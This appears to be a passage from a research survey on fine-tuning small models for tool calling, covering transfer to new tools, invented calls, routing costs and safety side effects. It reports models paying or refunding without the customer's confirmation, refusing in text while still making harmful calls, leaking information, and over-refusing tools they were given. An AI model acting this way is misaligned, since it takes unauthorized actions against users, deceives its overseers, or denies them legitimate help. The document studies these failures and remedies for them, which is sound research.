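Zhou and colleagues tested the models, without further training, on four tool collections they had not trained on. The 8-billion model beat the best Maverick set-up on three of them, including a much larger set of ToolBench tools, where it scored 25.8% against 20.8%. It lost on TaskBench, 72.8% to 80.6%, but that test has only 103 requests. Most of the benefit on new tools came from supervised fine-tuning. On the larger ToolBench set, GRPO added 1.9 points for the 8-billion model and 0.5 for the 4-billion one.

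The method assumes that no step needs the result of another, so it fits the flight and hotel but not the car rental. The reward doesn't train the model to recognize when it needs a step the user never mentions, such as the location search.

Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning should come before reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues got 36.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone, 35.7% with GRPO alone and 41.5% with both. In Qian and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 400 examples before reinforcement learning lowered its final score from 58.4% to 39.3%. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning first helped Qwen2.5 7B slightly and hurt Qwen3 8B. It may help most when the model can't yet complete the procedure, since GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes.

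### More invented calls

Reinforcement learning can also make a model call tools that it doesn't have. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests that need one of 296 tools and then withheld the tool. In one test the model had no tools at all, and in the other it had only an unrelated one. The right response is to say that the task can't be done, and a judge model counted the replies that made up a tool or misused the unrelated one. The results for Qwen2.5 7B show these replies in percent, along with its score on the kind of task it trained on:

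| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | No tools | Only an unrelated tool | Score on trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Preference training shows the model pairs of replies, one better than the other. It undid much of the damage but also about half of the improvement on the trained tasks. The instruction in the prompt had almost no effect. Over the same training, the model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have concluded that the model had improved.

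Yin and colleagues attribute the rise in invented calls mainly to the written reasoning. As smaller support, they found that GRPO on school mathematics also increased invented calls, although it involved no tools. Their main comparison doesn't settle the cause, because the version with reasoning also learned far more overall. The test with an unrelated tool is also harsh, because its prompt tells the model to think and then make a function call. Even Llama 3.1 8B without this training failed it 99.7% of the time.

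Other training runs had mixed effects. Qian and colleagues' training raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 7B declined when no tool fitted from 62.7% to 76.7%, but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter version's rate from 82.5% to 56.4%. The smaller model's high starting score may partly reflect how rarely it called any tool, since it made a call in only 44% of cases that needed one. Cheng and colleagues' model lost 6 points on tasks with a missing tool, while its separate hallucination score on BFCL hardly changed, going from 80.5% to 81.8%.

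The rewards are a likely reason. If every training task needs a call, an attempt that declines can never beat one that calls, so the model never learns when to decline. Cheng and colleagues' formulas are undefined for a task whose correct solution contains no calls, because both halves would divide by zero. The reward in *Bench2Robust* also has no positive term for correctly giving up.

Changing the training tasks can supply the missing comparison. *ASTRA* (2026) found that models trained with only the tools they needed did worst, and that adding irrelevant tools taught them which ones not to use. In about a fifth of the 13,517 training examples used by Abdelaziz and colleagues, a needed tool is missing or the right response is to make no call.

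## Whether the repairs hold on new tools, and what they cost

Most of the gains from training were measured on the tools used in training or on similar ones. But developers often rename, merge and replace tools, and if a repair fails whenever they do, they have to train the model again. Liu and colleagues, who had used 32 tool designs to show how much success depends on the form of the tools, also measured how far training removes that dependence.

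### Training on one tool design or seven

They trained Qwen3 4B on 2,000 requests from eight of their 12 areas of household and personal technology, and kept the other four for testing. SFT used LoRA to train on correct sequences of calls. GRPO rewarded completing the task, gave partial credit for each correct action, and penalized unnecessary actions and broken rules. Each method had two versions, one that used only the original tools and one that rotated through seven tool designs, including the original tools, merged tools, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery.

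Liu and colleagues compared these with two cheaper repairs. One added a sentence to the prompt that explained the design. For schema discovery, it told the model to look up an area's actions and argument names before its first call there. The other was constrained decoding, which forced the first call of each task to fit the schema. This table gives the untrained model's success in percent and the change in percentage points, averaged over three training runs for SFT and GRPO:

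| Tool design | Untrained | Added instruction | Constrained decoding | SFT, original tools | SFT, seven designs | GRPO, original tools | GRPO, seven designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools | 77 | not needed | 0 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| All tools in an area merged | 36 | +28 | +29 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transactions | 28 | +6 | −11 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | +45 | +2 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
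| Reference resolution | 77 | +3 | +7 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| No descriptions | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |

Training with the original tools did little to improve scores on the three hard designs, regardless of the training method. Training on seven designs repaired the failures on all three, and GRPO did so without lowering the score on any design in the table.

Adding one sentence to the prompt took almost no effort and recovered more than half of what GRPO gained on merged tools and schema discovery. How well such simple repairs work depends on the model, though. Constrained decoding raised Gemma 4 12B from 0% to 50% on merged tools but lowered Qwen3.5 4B by 12 points. An even simpler option for a developer who controls the harness is to show the model separate tools and translate its calls into the merged form. Qwen3 4B scored 77% with separate tools before GRPO, compared with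 79% with merged tools after it.

The losses from SFT are less certain than the table suggests. Four runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 42% and 84% on the original tools, so individual runs can differ greatly from the average loss of 8 points. The wording of the training requests also mattered. They followed templates, while the test requests were chatty and full of asides. When Liu and colleagues rewrote 2,000 training examples in a conversational style, average success in the four untrained areas was 70%, compared with 47% for the templated version. GRPO also used the templated requests but caused no loss, probably because it reinforces the model's own successful attempts rather than pushing it towards one fixed answer.

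GRPO also needed training without a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, and a harness that rejected invalid calls. Many training set-ups include such a penalty, and even a small one cut success on schema discovery from 75% to 25% in an earlier version of the experiment. In runs that trained on transactions, success on schema discovery reached 49% when the harness rejected invalid calls and 8% when it ran its best interpretation of them. This fits Ronacher's guess that Claude models learned to add stray fields because they were trained in a harness that tolerated them.

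Liu and colleagues conclude that training repairs failures with a tool design only if the training data include that design. Their runs that trained on a single design show some exceptions. SFT on transactions alone raised success with merged tools from 37% to 75%, although no training example contained a merged tool. These spillovers are hard to predict, and some are harmful. For example, SFT on schema discovery alone lowered the score on the original tools by 16 points.

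### New areas, new designs and real benchmarks

In the four areas left out of training, SFT kept on average 43% of its gain on transactions and 67% on schema discovery, while GRPO kept 65% and 71%. The model had therefore learned something about the procedures themselves, beyond the tools it practised on.

Unfamiliar designs were harder. Liu and colleagues trained another version of the model with SFT on seven changes to the tools and tested it on changes it had not seen:

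| Designs in the test | Change from the untrained model, in points |
|---|---|
| Changes in the training data | +14.6 |
| A stronger form of a trained change, such as a number range split into five tools when training had split it into two | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| New ways of organising whole areas of tools | +1.2 |
| New kinds of splitting and merging | −2.4 |

They also tested the GRPO model on four existing benchmarks whose tools they had rewritten in the same ways. Success rose by an average of 3 points on tool designs in the training data and 0.3 points on the others. The largest gain was 21 points, on the shop tasks of τ²-bench with merged tools. With the benchmarks' original tools, the trained model gained 8 to 12 points on the two parts of τ²-bench, where it also played the customer, but lost 10 points on MCP-Atlas, a test built on real Model Context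 Protocol services. These figures come from one training run.

The training method that works best on tasks like the training data may not work best on new ones. In a separate study on airline tasks, SFT beat GRPO by 40 points on tasks from the same generator as the training data, but GRPO beat SFT by 10 points on the airline part of τ²-bench.

### When a small model "matches" a frontier model

These results limit the claim that a fine-tuned small model can equal a frontier model. Such claims usually apply to the same tools, format and kind of request as in training, as when Zhou and colleagues' model beat Llama 4 Maverick on ToolBench and Yu and colleagues' Qwen3 8B led the frontier models on BFCL and API-Bank.

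Kovalenko and Redchych offer a more direct test of new tools. They fine-tuned four small models on office tasks with 18 tools for calendars, email, contacts and to-do lists, mixed with public tool-calling data. They then tested the models on an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training. These are the shares of tasks completed, in percent:

| Model | Office, before | Office, after | Shop, before | Shop, after |
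|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 53 | 99 | 74 | 83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25 | 99 | 13 | 54 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 11 | 69 | 14 | 40 |
| Falcon3 3B | 4 | 99 | 8 | 35 |

Every model improved in the shop, so some of the training carried over to new tools. The transfer was better than in Liu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar designs, perhaps because the shop tools had an ordinary design and the models mainly had to call them at the right time and avoid wasted steps. But three models that scored 99% in the office ranged from 35% to 83% in the shop, a difference that testing only on familiar tools would not have shown.

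### Calling too often, or hardly at all

Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to call a tool when none fit. On such questions in BFCL, Qwen3 4B correctly made no call 88.8% of the time before Kovalenko and Redchych trained it and 75.0% after. Qwen3 1.7B fell from 81.2% to 35.4%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that models without this training also make this mistake, with top models calling an irrelevant tool on about 20% of such questions and open models on up to 37.5%.

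The trained model usually picked the tool closest in topic. When asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that computes the internal rate of return, which is a different quantity. Every public example in its training data contained a call, so its training included no request that resembled a tool's purpose but needed something else.

An earlier version of the data had caused the opposite fault. About 780 of the public conversations contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on them, Qwen3 4B answered 374 of 400 simple BFCL questions without a call, often saying that it lacked the tool it had just been given. Its score on the questions written by the benchmark's makers fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. It still completed 99% of the office tasks, so the fault would have gone unnoticed without an outside test. Removing those conversations raised the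 score to 84.8%, but it also left the data with fewer examples of declining.

To restore the model's refusals when no tool fits, Kovalenko and Redchych took public requests, removed the right tools and offered one to three others on the same topic. They kept the cases where the untrained model declined and used its replies as training answers. With 1,500 of these examples, the model made no call on 89.6% of the questions with no suitable tool, slightly more often than before any training.

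The repair made the model act without permission more often in the shop. Over 547 tasks, the untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded seven times without the customer's confirmation. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 24, and the new examples raised it to 64. Those examples taught the model to call a tool when one fits and decline when none does, which seems to have made it less likely to ask first. Stating in each tool's description whether its effect can be undone, and varying the tool names in training, lowered the figure only from 24 to 19.

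Other training examples of declining, office tasks with the necessary tool missing, made Qwen3 4B no better at rejecting irrelevant tools. They also made Falcon3 3B almost stop using tools it had not seen, and its calls per shop task fell from 6.2 to 0.01.

Very small models may have little capacity to learn both when to call a tool and when not to. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a model with 500 million parameters that made no call on 15.3% of questions with irrelevant tools. Training on longer conversations mostly taught it not to call tools. It then made no call on 90.7% of those questions, but its score on simple questions that needed a call fell from 22.7% to 0.7%.

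### Weaker refusal of harmful requests

Fine-tuning for agent work can also weaken a model's refusals, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three small models on ordinary examples of web browsing and tested them on ordinary and harmful web tasks. All figures are percentages, before and after training:

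| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 |

After training, all three models completed at least twice as many harmful tasks, but not always for the same reason. Llama 3.1 8B refused less often. The other two refused slightly more often, so their increase must come mainly from being better at web tasks, including harmful ones. A fix that restores refusals would address only one of these causes. On coding tasks, refusals fell for all three models after similar training.

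Fine-tuning can make a model comply with more harmful requests, depending on the training data and method. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data usually had this effect, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After 200 steps on instruction data, it complied with 34% to 59% when trained with LoRA and 54% to 84% when all its weights were trained.

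None of that data contained tool calls, so the study doesn't show which pattern a set of tool-call examples would follow. Hahm and colleagues' results suggest that web and coding examples are not safe by default. Larger models can also become less safe. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information in a staged scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%.

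Reinforcement learning can produce a weakness that ordinary safety tests miss. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search tool. The trained models refused plain harmful requests about as often as before. But when the prompt led them to search before replying, their search queries scored up to 70% lower on safety than the original models' queries.

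An evaluation has to check a model's tool calls as well as its text, because the model may refuse in writing and make the call anyway. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small models harmful requests and a tool that fetches web pages. About a third of the resulting calls came with a written refusal in the same reply, so an evaluation that read only the text would have counted those replies as refusals.

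Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Hahm and colleagues make the model begin each reply with a fixed phrase. Starting every reply with "I can't" made Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmful web task but halved its success on ordinary ones. They therefore had a stronger model propose phrases and kept the one that best combined refusal with ordinary success. Refusals rose by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, and success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8 points. But Llama 3.1 8B still refused only 36% of the harmful coding tasks.
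- Yang and colleagues used the model's hidden states to find a direction that separates harmful searches from safe ones, and penalised movement along it during training. This restored the original safety level without lowering accuracy, and it added 0.3% to the computation.
- Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 3 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B, calls on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 points, and the models still made at least 95% of the ordinary calls. The same training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four, and two of them stopped calling the tool on ordinary requests.

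The first two remedies are plausible because the models still seem to recognise harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that probes fitted to the original models separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions. The difference between the two kinds of request faded only at the point where the model begins its answer. A remedy that acts there, or that keeps training from shifting the model's internal states, doesn't have to reteach the model what is harmful.

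### Training against sending hard calls elsewhere

The computation for a single training run is cheap. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 21,000 examples in about 10 hours on one A100 processor. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to continue training a fine-tuned model, and each run took about 24 hours on one GH200, a newer and faster processor. At the $1.50 an hour that Karmakar and Chatterjee assume for a machine that runs a small model, these runs would cost about $15 and $36, though the GH200 probably rents for more. Generating the training data may add about $75, as it did for Crouse and colleagues. The total is therefore likely to stay below $200 if someone else has already worked out the method.

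Most of the expense comes after the first repair, because a new base model needs another training run and a new tool design may need one too. After each run, someone has to check that the model still does the main task, refuses when it should, and avoids needless calls and unconfirmed payments. Developers can keep the test of a new tool design small. Liu and colleagues found that testing each design on about 100 real requests ranked the designs nearly as well as using all 2,748. Simple one-call tests were a poor substitute, since Qwen3 4B passed nearly all of them on the four existing benchmarks after GRPO but hardly improved on the tasks.

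The alternative is routing, in which the small model handles the easy calls and a larger model gets the rest. *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost of a call:

cost = (1 − *α*) × *c*(small) + *α* × (*c*(check) + *c*(large))

Here *α* is the share of calls that go to the larger model, and *c*(check) is the cost of trying the small model first. If the small model and the check each cost a tenth as much as a call to the large model, sending 20% of calls to the large model costs 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.30 times as much as sending them all, a saving of 70%.

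The formula leaves out whether the right calls go to the larger model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tests this by comparing each router with one that sends the same share of requests to the larger model at random. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 90%. Sending a random fifth of the requests to the large model gives 66%, so a router that sends a fifth and also reaches 66% is no better than chance at picking out the hard requests. Suvarna and colleagues found that small models are themselves poor judges of which requests are hard.

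Cascades, which try a cheap model first and move up only if its answer fails a check, have a further cost when used for agents. *Brick* (2026) points out that a cascade restarts from the cheapest model at every step, so a ten-step task can include ten wasted attempts. Even so, in *AgentRouter* (2026), a cascade over four models cost 44.1% less than GPT-4o alone and completed 96.8% as many multi-step tasks, though GPT-4o was already an old model by then.

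A system that chooses a model by the type of call doesn't have to judge how hard each call is. In the home-automation system built by Kasnesis and colleagues, the type of each call is known in advance, so a fixed setting can assign a model to each type. In their offline test, models of about 4 to 12 billion parameters, without extra training, sorted requests, labelled actions and controlled devices, while Claude Sonnet 5 did the planning and wrote the code. This combination scored 93.9%, compared with 95.4% for Sonnet alone, and cost 82% less.

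Training can save less money once a system routes its calls this way. The live version of that system, which used a mid-size local model for routine calls, cut the cost per request from about 5.4 cents to 1.5 cents. Even if a trained small model took over the planning and coding without any loss, it would save at most the remaining 1.5 cents. A $150 training budget would take about 10,000 requests to recover, not counting anyone's time. Training makes more sense when requests number in the millions and the tools rarely change, or when no data may leave the device, which rules out a larger model.
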